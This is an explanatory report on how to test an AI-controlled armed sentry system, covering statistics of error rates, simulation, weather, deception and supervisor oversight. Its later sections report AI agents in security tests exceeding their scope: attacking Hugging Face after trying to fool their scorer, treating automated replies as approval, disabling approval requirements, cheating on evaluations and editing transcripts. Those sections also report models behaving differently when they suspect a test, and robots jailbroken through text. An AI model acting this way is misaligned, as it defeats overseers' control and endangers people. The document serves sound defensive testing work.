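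A good core can also fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, it has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. The testers could instead agree beforehand to allow one error in about 4,740 trials. That gives the same 95% confidence, and the good core's chance of failing falls to about 8%. They can't run the shorter test, see one error and then switch to the longer one. If engineers correct the core after an error, they have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

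All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 30 volunteers each walk past the robots 100 times, and the core makes no errors. If the core's errors depend entirely on what somebody looks like, each volunteer's walks after the first add no information. The testers then have 30 independent trials rather than 3,000, and can only rule out error rates above about 10%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between, and statisticians have a rough correction for them:

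effective number of trials = number of trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If each person walks 100 times and ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 trials give about as much information as 275 independent ones. It would be much better to recruit 3,000 people for one walk each, or at least to change the clothes, weather and route between walks.

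Video makes the problem worse because a camera can take hundreds of nearly identical pictures of one walk. Kramer and colleagues left a one-second gap between the stretches of video used for training and those used for testing, and they estimated the uncertainty from whole stretches rather than single pictures. But they split individual recordings between training and testing, so many of the same people and places probably appeared in both.

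Even testing for an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 431,000 staged encounters if each of the 144 combinations had its own 2,995 trials. With 59 trials each, the total falls to about 8,500, but 59 trials without an error can only rule out error rates above 5%.

### The limit on what testing can prove

The 300 years in the table are one example of how testing can take impractically long to confirm a very low failure rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. When they applied this method to six real programs,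 finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood wrote in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

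Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that receives inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. The guard site seems to qualify, since it has only one encounter every three minutes. If a computer could process a stored encounter in a tenth of a second, 55 million would take about two months. But somebody would have to collect or simulate 55 million encounters that differ in realistic ways, and know the right answer to each one.

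The target applies to the whole system, so the recognition test has to account for only part of it. In the earlier example, the core needs an error rate of 1 in 1,000, and the supervisor and interlock have to stop nearly all of the resulting wrongful shots. Testing each layer briefly and multiplying the results would again mean assuming that the layers fail independently, and an example from Butler and Finelli shows how large the error can be. Three programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the system fails if two fail together. If the programs fail independently, that happens about three times in 10 billion hours. The true rate could be about 300 times higher, at once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would most likely still find no joint failure.

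Testers can avoid part of this problem by trying the interlock on encounters that the core has already got wrong. If it stops the shot in all of 299 such encounters, they can claim that it lets through fewer than 1 in 100 of the core's mistakes, whether or not the two systems fail independently. Together with 2,995 trials of the core without an error, this supports a joint rate of 1 in 100,000 with at least 90% confidence. The core has to make those 299 mistakes in a larger set of encounters, which takes about 20 months at the site's assumed rate. The site's target is still about 180 times lower than the joint rate. Further safeguards and the supervisor have to make up the difference, and the evidence for them will be partly engineering argument.

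### Recorded, staged and simulated encounters

Recordings from the site's own cameras show real visitors behaving naturally. One month provides about 15,000 encounters with harmless people. If these were independent and the core classified them all correctly, its rate of false hostile classifications would be below about 1 in 5,000. But they may not be independent, because the same 100 employees may account for most of them. A month also includes only about one intruder, and recordings made in July don't test the core in snow. People have to label the recordings, and they should do so without seeing the core's classifications, which they might copy.

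A computer can do some of the labelling, but it may throw out the most useful cases. Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026), in *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, studied pictures from solar-construction sites where their company's robots work. Their automatic process discarded a picture if it couldn't reliably estimate the positions of a worker's joints. By four different checks, workers who were kneeling, squatting or bending deeply passed this filter only a quarter to two-thirds as often as others. Nobody manually checked the rejected pictures, so the exact figures are uncertain. If testers at the guard site used a similar filter, pictures of a mechanic kneeling by the gate might never appear in the test.

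In staged encounters, testers control what happens and know the right answer, but the tests are slow. At three minutes each, 2,995 encounters take about 150 hours, or four working weeks, for one set of conditions. Testers also can't schedule fog, and volunteers who play attackers may not move like people who are afraid or angry.

Simulation can produce millions of encounters in any weather, and it lets testers change one thing at a time. Agarwal and colleagues used it to isolate the effect of posture. They generated 200 construction scenes several times, with 968 people in the same positions each time. A detector found 54.6% of the people when they stood upright, and about 17 percentage points fewer when they were kneeling, bending or in other poses from the site. Bending also makes people look smaller, but in a separate comparison of 130 people, a difference of about 18 points remained after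 the researchers shrank the upright figures to match.

The same experiment exposed a weakness of simulation, because detection depended as much on the design of the digital people as on their posture. Replacing an earlier set of figures with the new set raised detection by about 17 points, although both sets stood upright in the same scenes. The comparison between postures is still informative because the figures stayed the same, but the 54.6% result is a poor guide to how many real workers the detector would find. The detector had also learned to recognise construction workers from only 200 pictures, and a better one might be less sensitive to such details.

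To check a simulator against reality, the testers at the guard site could do the following:

1. Stage 300 real encounters and record the position, clothing, posture, light and weather in each.
2. Rebuild the same 300 encounters in the simulator.
3. Run the same version of the core on both sets.
4. Compare the results encounter by encounter, using a limit on disagreement that they set beforehand.
5. Repeat the comparison in conditions that nobody used to adjust the simulator.

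The fourth step has to compare individual errors as well as totals. Suppose the core gets 30 encounters wrong in reality and 30 wrong in the simulator. If only three encounters go wrong in both, that is no more than chance would produce, so the simulator can't predict which people the core will misjudge. If 25 go wrong in both, it probably can, at least in the conditions the testers compared. Agreement on dry days, for example, doesn't show that the simulator is accurate in fog.

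Testers can also use several methods and check the results against each other. Farrell and colleagues describe this approach for a robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot should hand over a table leg only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right, and the engineers checked that decision with both mathematical verification and simulated tests. For the guard site, simulation is most useful for finding mistakes, because testers can stage any encounter the core fails in the simulator and see whether the mistake is real. A million simulated passes give them much less to check, and those results may not hold at the real site, since the wheeled robot strayed much further in reality than in simulation.

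### Darkness, rain and changed surroundings

Detectors can deteriorate badly in conditions missing from their training. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures of traffic on clear days. They then tested them, without further training, on 3,134 pictures from another collection, taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. The score for detecting people, which combines missed and false detections, fell as follows:

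| Condition | Fall in the score for people, across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Night | 35–49% |
| Rain | 21–27% |
| Fog | 9–13% |
| Snow | 1–11% |

One detector found 55% of the people on clear days and 36% at night. Around three-quarters of its reports of people were correct in both cases, so a supervisor would see no noticeable rise in false alarms at night and would have no reason to suspect that the detector was missing many more people.

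Mahin and colleagues attribute the falls to weather and light. However, the two collections also differed in their streets and cameras, and the second had no clear-weather test to separate these causes. Separating them matters less for the guard site, because a core from another site will also face new surroundings and new weather together. The results suggest that leaving conditions out of training is risky, but they don't show how badly a core trained on night-time pictures would do at night.

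The detectors also differed in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. For three of them, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers stayed below 3 percentage points in all conditions. For another, it grew from 44 points on clear days to 58 at night. A rule such as "recommend force only if 99% sure" would be useless with that detector. Testers therefore also have to check whether the core's stated confidence matches its accuracy in each condition.

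Better sensors help the system detect people. *SAMFusion* (2025) combines several types of sensor and weights them differently depending on distance. Its score for detecting pedestrians 50 to 80 metres away exceeded those of earlier methods by up to 35% in daylight and 17% at night. But extra sensors can't replace missing training examples. In the rescue-robot experiment, programs that combined a laser scanner with colour and thermal cameras also failed to find people lying down when examples of people in that position were removed from the training data.

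*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that pedestrian detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, were seen from the side, or had their lower body hidden, for instance by a parked car. A visitor waiting behind a low wall at the guard site could fit all three descriptions.

### Clothing that makes people harder to detect

Clothes meant to make people visible can make them harder to detect. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark, to test whether the cars would detect it and brake. They tested 26 combinations of street lighting, headlights, clothing and crossing direction, with up to three trials each. They followed preset rules for when to stop, such as after two trials in a row in which the car hardly slowed.

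In 167 trials, the Honda hit the mannequin 84% of the time, the Mazda 88% and the Subaru 2%, so the combined rate of 59% is not representative of any of them. The most worrying result was that neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. Both cars had slowed in some trials when it wore plain black. The Subaru's only collision was also with a mannequin wearing the strips. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which supported the study, called the problem "untenable" in the IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

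The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on fluorescent material, and the experiment didn't test whether that would make a difference. It was also much too small to establish a low failure rate. Even if the Subaru's 53 trials were independent, a single collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of about 9%. But the experiment is good evidence that a small change in clothing can defeat a system already on sale. Maintenance workers in reflective clothing will also visit the guard site, so its test should include them.

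Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design for the mannequin. A sentry test that never changes may likewise encourage them to design for the test. The approving authority could publish the kinds of encounter it will use but keep the particular people, clothes and places secret.

### People who try to deceive the system

In the best-known test of deception, engineers working for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA trained a detection robot for six days on US Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded by moving in unusual ways or hiding behind everyday objects. Paul Scharre describes the test in a 2023 book, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. Scharre said that the result did not indicate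 what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about current systems.

A test like this one can expose a serious weakness in a day with only a handful of people, but it can't show that there isn't one. If eight independent attempts all defeat a detector, testers can be 95% confident that such attempts succeed at least 69% of the time. If the detector catches all eight, then with the same confidence they can only rule out a success rate above 31%. Some of the Marines worked in pairs, so this test had fewer than eight independent attempts.

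More trials with ordinary visitors won't show how well the system recognises intruders, because the formula assumes that encounters come at random from the same mix, whereas an intruder chooses the encounter. He may try to stay unseen, look harmless or pass for an employee, and he can try again if he fails. The site's owner should therefore ask a separate team to attempt all three tactics, and record how many attempts the team made, how long it had and what it knew about the core. After engineers have corrected a weakness, new people should test the system, since the first team may keep using methods that worked before. The detailed results should go only to those who need them.

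An intruder may also pretend to be injured or to surrender. To guard against this, designers might set the core to require stronger evidence of surrender, but it would then reject more people who really are giving up. This precaution is less justified for a robot than for a human guard, because a robot doesn't need to protect itself. Testers should use whatever setting the designers choose when they measure how often the core rejects a genuine surrender.

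## Testing the AI that decides and coordinates

The central AI can identify everyone correctly and still make a bad decision. For example, it might recognise a mechanic at the north fence and send the robot guarding the gate to light his work, just as an intruder reaches the gate. The right way to test for such mistakes depends on how the AI makes its decisions.

### Three kinds of core

A core with fixed rules follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as "play the warning when somebody comes within 10 metres of the fence". Testers can read the rules and sometimes prove mathematically that the program never breaks a given limit. They can also test the edges of each rule, with people at 9.9, 10 and 10.1 metres, because programmers often make mistakes there. If the rules depend on five settings with three values each, there are 243 combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can cover every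 pair of values. Those 11 tests will trigger any fault that depends on only one or two settings.

A trained controller has learned which action to take from examples or by trial and error. One example is the neural network that steered Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot. Such a controller can make mistakes far from any edge case a person would think of, so testers have to sample many situations, and engineers should put a runtime monitor around it. Once engineers freeze its learned parameters, though, it normally gives the same output for the same input.

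An agentic core built on a language model might receive the goal "keep the site secure without bothering the staff". It could then query two cameras, send a robot to look, read the result, change its plan and keep a note for next time. It may take different steps when the same scene is repeated. Testers therefore have to judge the whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory, and run each scene many times.

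There is no public evidence that any deployed sentry robot has an agentic core. Richard and colleagues mention the Pentagon's Agent Network, announced in June 2026, which comes closer to having one than the old border turrets do. Its AI agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, but the network supports staff work rather than sentry duty.

A designer can also combine the three kinds. If a language model plans the patrols and fixed rules control every use of force, a bad plan can leave part of the fence unwatched but can't cause a weapon to fire. This design fits a hypothesis in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) that an organisation can trust a generative AI system only as far as its safeguards match the authority it gives the AI. The paper offers this hypothesis for others to test, based on interviews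 with 18 senior practitioners about software engineering with generative AI, one of them from defence surveillance.

### Eight assumptions that agentic systems weaken

Richard and colleagues studied how armed forces test AI for command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each practice, they asked what it takes for granted about the system. They found eight assumptions and argue that agentic systems weaken all of them. At the guard site, this could happen as follows:

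| What established tests assume | How an agentic core could undermine it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one example of each | Two orders to move a robot look alike, but one leaves the gate unwatched during a delivery |
| Testers know what information the system will receive | The core chooses which cameras and records to consult |
| The set of connected machines and tools stays fixed | Somebody connects the visitor-booking system after the test |
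| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small early difference between two runs changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The core's memory grows every night, although nobody installs an update |
| The objective stays fixed | The core begins to treat "fewer alarms" as the goal |
| Results for the parts carry over to the whole | A patrol plan and a charging plan each work, but together they leave the fence empty |
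| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Recommendations arrive faster than the supervisor can check them |

Changes to the core after testing weaken the argument in the assurance case, because there is less reason to expect the system in use to behave like the one that was tested. A change in the core's objective is especially hard to detect. If the core stops raising alarms about the east path, the supervisor can't tell from the missing alarms alone whether it has correctly learned that cleaners use that path or has drifted towards avoiding alarms.

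Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "the core behaves safely". They think it could support ten narrower claims if the methods mature:

- **What the system may do.** The owner trusts the core only for a defined role under stated conditions. Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final result looks acceptable. A separate check compares dangerous actions with explicit rules before they take effect.
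- **How it changes.** Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation. They can trace the change to a cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach every part of the system that relied on the wrong information, in time to matter.
- **How several agents work together.** Testers can measure how far the assembled system departs from the results for its parts. They can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its source, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the whole.

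The separate check on dangerous actions is the most useful of these for an armed site, and the interlock on authority already provides a simple version. Correction is more difficult. If the core wrongly records a cleaner as suspicious, then copies the suspicion into a summary and changes the patrols because of it, deleting the original record won't undo either change. The claim about new goals has the weakest support, since the proposed warning signs depend on thresholds that nobody has validated.

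The review excluded fixed rules and older kinds of machine learning, so it gives no reason to reject established tests for cores built on them. The researchers relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with experts they knew personally. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the methods and ran no tests. They named supervision as the eighth assumption but did not assess it, because that requires experiments with people and a measured baseline of the system's normal behaviour. The review is therefore a good guide to the arguments an assurance case needs, but owners can't use it to estimate how often an agentic core would fail.

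### A test with two conflicting reports

A narrow claim for the invented site might be that the core never orders force without a valid approval when two robots' reports conflict and contact is intermittent. To test it, engineers replace the weapons with recorders and stage a scene at 2 a.m. A volunteer playing a mechanic kneels at the north fence. Robot 4 reports a person with a long object. Robot 7, on the other side, last reported that nobody was there, but it lost contact eight seconds ago, two seconds before the volunteer arrived.

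Before each run, testers record the starting state, including the software versions, the map, every robot's position and battery level, the clocks, the contents of the core's memory and the schedule of link failures. They also have to check the machines themselves, because a settings file can be wrong. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had AI models attack a simulated company network. A misconfigured router let the models bypass the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. At the guard site, if a link stayed up when it was scheduled to fail, the core would look better than it is.

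The testers also write down what the core may do:

| By itself | Only with the supervisor's approval | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Request a new picture, move a third robot, turn on a light, play a warning or alert the supervisor | Order one robot to use force against one identified person | Treat silence or an automated message as approval, alter an interlock, timer or record, or use an unlisted connection |

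Anything missing from the table counts as forbidden. In another AISI cyber test in 2026, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed several systems as out of scope but included no rules on how the agents could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause.

One run of the scene would prove little, because it could easily miss an occasional failure. AISI ran its challenge 122 times with several models and found unauthorised actions in only 10 runs. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the combined rate doesn't describe any particular model. At the guard site, testers could combine ten schedules of link failures with three versions of the core's memory and repeat each combination ten times, for 300 runs. If the runs were independent, 300 without a forbidden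 order would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. To save time, testers could feed recorded footage to the real core and robots in most runs and use volunteers at the fence in the rest.

A score based only on the ending would reward luck. For example, the core might label the mechanic a threat and order robot 7 to fire without approval, but the order never arrives because the link is down. Nobody gets hurt, and the mechanic walks away. Testers therefore score each step:

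| Step | Good behaviour | Failure that a harmless ending could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the reports | Keeps both, with the time of each picture | Merges them into one confident track |
| Weigh them | Treats robot 7's old picture as weak evidence | Treats the old picture as current |
| Investigate | Requests a new picture or sends a robot that can be spared | Takes the only robot from the gate |
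| Inform | Shows the supervisor the disagreement and labels the man "unsure" | Shows only "threat" |
| Reconnect | Cancels orders from before the gap | Sends robot 7 an old order again |

A simple program can check some of this from a log with reliable times. For instance, it could check whether every order to use force followed an approval for the same robot and the same person, regardless of how the core worded its plan. Deciding whether the core could spare a third robot takes more judgement. An AI judge could read all 300 runs, but Richard and colleagues report that no AI judge did well on every type of task in the first benchmark with expert labels. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. An AI judge is therefore better suited to choosing which runs people should read than to deciding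 whether the core passes.

People need to read the records of successful runs too, because a central AI can get a good score by breaking the rules. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability tests and reviews the records by hand to keep it from inflating the results. According to The Decoder, the five models in that study tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

At the guard site, the whole test ends if the core orders the use of force without a valid approval, even if an interlock would have blocked the order, or if it tries to alter an interlock or a record. Testers must not average such a failure with 299 good runs. They save the logs and the core's memory, engineers look for the cause, and the corrected version starts again from the first run. Lesser failures count towards a limit agreed beforehand.

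### What a single pass score hides

If nothing ends the test early, the core might pass 291 of the 300 runs, or 97%. In this example, it passes 269 of 270 runs with nine of the link schedules. With the tenth, contact returns just after robot 7 has entered its safe state, and the core passes only 22 of 30 runs because it keeps sending the robot old orders. The overall score doesn't show that the core fails more than a quarter of the time in a situation that any weak radio link could produce.

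Small error rates also add up over long sequences. If the core gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task without an error only 82% of the time. In an agentic core, the steps aren't independent. Each one supplies information to the next, so a single early mistake, such as the wrong time on a picture, can make every later step wrong.

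The core's saved memory can also cause failures. Suppose that after a week of fog, the core saved a note that robot 7 is unreliable. On the next clear night it may ignore robot 7, even if that robot has the only good view of the mechanic. A test that starts with an empty memory would not find this fault. The three memories in the 300-run test could be an empty one, a copy from a core that has worked for 30 days, and the same copy without the note about robot 7. If the core fails with the note and succeeds without it, the note is probably the cause.

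Richard and colleagues describe this method, which they call state fuzzing. They also describe a way to replay a recorded run with one deliberate change. Both require good records. A replay can reproduce only recorded messages, and few systems record where each item in memory came from.

Problems can also arise between agents that each passed their own tests. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, each of two models complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests when attacked alone. The attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by using the two together. The attacker chose that combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a normal team of agents would fail. But it shows that testing each agent separately can't establish that the team is safe.

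Comparing teams also requires many runs. Richard and colleagues report that the effects claimed for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If one design for the site's core passes 9 of 10 runs and another passes 8, the owner has no good reason to prefer the first.

### Injecting faults into the assembled system

In fault injection, testers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. The conflicting-reports test does this with the radio link, and testers can do the same elsewhere at the guard site:

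| Injected fault | What a good system does |
|---|---|
| Robot 7's clock runs eight seconds slow | Detects the difference and stops trusting the times on its pictures |
| Robot 4 reports a threat where nobody is standing | Keeps the report separate until another sensor confirms it |
| The supervisor's refusal never arrives | Waits, because silence is not approval |
| The core restarts during an encounter | Discards the old approval and requests a new one |

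Testers should measure how far each fault spreads as well as whether anyone eventually notices it. One minute after robot 4's false report, they could count how many of the other eleven robots have changed their behaviour because of it. They can use the control diagram from STPA to choose which links to disturb. Richard and colleagues also recommend a published list of 14 ways teams of language-model agents fail. The list covers unclear instructions, poor coordination between agents and inadequate checking of results. Testers can use it to see which kinds of failure they have not yet injected.

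Designers can put a checker on each link to reject reports with obvious errors, such as a position outside the map or a picture with no time on it. But the checker can't recognise that a perfectly formatted report of a rifle is really about an umbrella, so testers should inject plausible false reports as well as broken ones.

Component tests are still worth doing first, because they are inexpensive and make faults easier to locate. An underwater-robot consultant told Bosch and colleagues that a customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of one button, and that the project would have to be broken into 250 testable parts. But 250 parts form 31,125 pairs, and some faults appear only when three or more parts interact. Only tests of the assembled system can show whether the important combinations work.

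Those tests should use the coordinating software, network and number of robots that the owner will deploy. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that coordinating software can affect the performance of agents about as much as the choice of model. A test with two robots would miss the backlog that forms when all twelve request help in fog. A small set of tests that covers every pair of settings gives less assurance for an agentic core than for fixed rules, because nobody has shown that the core's failures usually depend on only a few settings.

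### Agents that exceeded their assigned scope

The strongest evidence that capable agents may ignore limits comes from computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through a shared software system. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

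Many of the agents had accidentally received impossible tasks, and the attack grew out of their efforts to fool the program that scored them. METR examined 533 agents that were already active on the shared message board when the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined in, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, so the exact counts are uncertain. The main finding is much firmer because the investigators had more than 70,000 of the agents' own messages and files.

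In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the test to listed, local systems. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

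Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in some other tests. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports that one simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 about Sol. In one of the 34 cases, Astra switched off the requirement for approval of each action and then scheduled an automated job. Socket cautions that the better result does not show that Astra will respect its limits everywhere. The result is compatible with AISI's, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still be worse at one kind of attack.

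AISI's results and the attack on Hugging Face both came from cyber tests, where the agents' job was to break into computers. For its tests, AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The larger simulation included other software work, such as changing deployment scripts and scheduling automated jobs, but that is still very different from guarding a fence. The 29.2% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often a sentry core would exceed its authority. A core that can send only ten kinds of order also has far fewer ways to misbehave than an agent with internet access.

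Some of the failures could still occur at a guard site, and testers can look for them:

- The authority interlock should accept approval only from a device that the core can't imitate, and testers should check that an automated reply never counts.
- If a second recognition program shares a server with the core, testers should check that the two can't influence each other.
- Testers can give the core an impossible job, such as covering twelve posts with ten working robots. It should report that it can't, and it should not mark a broken robot as working.

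### Language models in control of robots

There is less evidence from physical machines. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how he and his colleagues tested a range of robots controlled by language models. The robots refused openly harmful commands, but the researchers could still get them to behave dangerously using only text. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as targets.

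Barez's article is an opinion piece and gives no success rates, so it can't show how common the problem is. The researchers were also trying to make the robots misbehave, which a site's own staff normally wouldn't do. But the trials are good evidence that a model's refusal of a direct command isn't a sufficient safeguard. The danger is greater if the core reads signs or listens to visitors, because strangers can then supply some of its input. Testers should confirm that nothing a visitor says or displays can change the core's permissions.

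Barez also explains why safety training for chatbots may not carry over to robots. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request whoever makes it, but the same physical movement can be safe or dangerous depending on what is nearby. Driving forward two metres is harmless on an empty path but may injure a child sitting there. He argues that no bench test can predict what this kind of robot will do in a messy new place, and calls for safeguards that work even if the AI is wrong, such as zones that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake. Tests can reveal many failures before deployment but not all of them, which is a strong reason to keep the interlocks outside the language model.

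### When the core recognises a test

A test is less informative if the core can detect that it is being tested. AISI called this the main limitation of its September results, because Astra may have behaved differently after detecting signs of a simulation.

A model might follow the rules more carefully when it recognises a test, which would make the results too optimistic. It might also take rules less seriously because it assumes nobody can get hurt, which is especially dangerous if the people are real. Anthropic describes four incidents in which testers told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In AISI's incident with Mythos 5, the model seems to have made a similar mistake even though the testers told it nothing false. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber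 test* quotes the agent's reasoning that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the agent still seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test.

The central AI at a guard site could recognise a test from clues such as forty intruders in one afternoon, volunteers who all wear new overalls, or a setting named "test mode". Testers can remove the obvious clues and spread staged encounters over ordinary working days. They can also measure the effect of the clues by staging 400 encounters that are otherwise alike, half with the clues and half without. If the AI breaks a rule in 2 of the 200 runs with clues and in 14 of the 200 without, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Testers then can't use the result from the runs with clues to support a claim about normal operation.

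This comparison detects only the effect of clues that the testers thought of. The core's written reasoning may reveal other clues, but it can be incomplete. The rules on force should therefore be the same whether or not the core concludes that it is in a test, and the interlocks should never depend on that conclusion. Otherwise, the core might use force against a real delivery driver whom it mistakes for a test volunteer.

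### What field evidence can add

Records from normal operation avoid many of these problems. Real visitors don't behave like volunteers, the core has its real memory, and faults occur in combinations that nobody planned. But examples of unusual events are slow to collect. Suppose two robots disagree in 1 of every 50 encounters, or ten times a day, and contact is intermittent 1% of the time. If disagreements and intermittent contact are unrelated, they would coincide about once every ten days, and collecting 300 examples would take more than eight years.

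Field records are therefore more useful for checking the tests than for replacing them. Suppose the core requested a new picture in 95% of staged disagreements but does so in only 60% of real ones. The staged scenes must have differed from normal work in some important way, and engineers can look for the difference before anyone gets hurt. Richard and colleagues also suggest running a frozen copy of the approved system on a sample of live data and comparing its decisions with those of the working core. If they begin to differ, the working core's accumulated memory may be the reason.

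In the field, it is often unclear whether the central AI made the right decision. For example, nobody may ever learn whether a visitor who turned back at the fence was an intruder. The supervisor also corrects some of the AI's mistakes before they have any effect, so the system should save each recommendation before the supervisor responds. Otherwise, the records will make the AI look better than it is.

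The core should not be the only source of those records. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the changes it saw were small. The robots keep command logs to reveal unauthorised access, and engineers can also check the core's records against these logs.

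## Testing whether the supervisor can intervene

The estimate of one wrongful use of force in about 55 years assumes that the supervisor approves only 1 in 100 of the core's mistakes. Testing the core cannot confirm that approval rate, because it depends on the supervisor, what they can see and how much time they have.

The supervisor needs information that can reveal an error by the core. A screen that shows "threat, rifle" beside a blurred still gives the supervisor no reason to disagree, whereas live video, a thermal image or a call to the guard at the gate might. Before considering fatigue or training, testers can measure this by showing well-rested supervisors 100 cases in which the core wrongly classified a person as hostile, using the normal screen and allowing unlimited time. If the supervisors recognise only 80 of these people as harmless, the site needs better pictures, because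 the owner can't assume that supervisors will miss fewer than 1 in 5 such errors, however well they are trained.

The supervisor also needs time to intervene. Richard and colleagues report that the time available is one of the strongest predictors of how well people take over from a remote system, and often matters more than experience. People who only monitor a machine notice its failures later, and must then work out what is happening before they can act.

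The supervisor has to be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If the supervisor must write a report after every refusal but not after an approval, approving is easier. The stop command also has to work when the core is faulty, so testers should time it from when the button is pressed until the last robot stops.

### Approving an action or stopping it

If the supervisor has fallen asleep, a robot that needs approval for each action does nothing, but a robot that acts unless the supervisor stops it carries on.

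Suppose a robot drives towards a cleaner at two metres per second. The supervisor takes four seconds to notice and one second to press the button, the signal takes half a second, and the robot needs two metres to brake. The robot travels 5.5 × 2 + 2 = 13 metres after the danger becomes visible. The stop command therefore protects the cleaner only if she is more than 13 metres away at that moment, and the robot's own movement interlock has to protect her at shorter distances.

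A stop command can prevent only shots the robot has not yet fired. A designer could make the system announce each shot and wait for an objection, but the system would then treat the supervisor's silence as consent.

### Twelve alarms in 30 seconds

Suppose a faulty update makes all 12 robots raise alarms at once, each about a different harmless person, and the core recommends force against all of them. The supervisor needs 10 seconds to check an alarm, and each recommendation expires after 30 seconds. One supervisor can check three. Assume that the supervisor judges those three correctly. What happens to the other nine people depends on a rule that the designers chose long before:

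| Situation | Silence means refusal | Silence means consent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault, 12 harmless people | The robots use force against nobody | The robots use force against 9 harmless people unless an interlock blocks it |
| Real attack, 12 intruders | 9 intruders meet no force | The robots use force against all 12 |

If such a fault occurs once in ten years, a system that treats the supervisor's silence as consent would send 90 wrongful commands to the interlocks per century. Interlocks that miss 1 in 100 would let through 0.9 wrongful shots, almost the site's whole allowance of one. The authority interlock couldn't help, because it would have to accept an expired timer as approval.

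The system should treat a supervisor's silence as refusal at this site, because harmless people vastly outnumber intruders. The drawback is the outcome in the lower left cell of the table, and guards have to be close enough to deal with it. One supervisor checking everything alone would have 2.5 seconds for each person. Four supervisors could check all 12 alarms in time, but the owner would have to pay four people on every shift for an event that happens once in ten years.

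A single button that stops every robot from using force but leaves the cameras, lights and alarms working would be more useful to the supervisor. Twelve simultaneous alarms at a site that normally has one every two days are strong evidence of a fault. Testers should check that supervisors recognise this pattern and press the button, because under pressure they may instead start with the first alarm on the list.

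### The Patriot shootings of 2003

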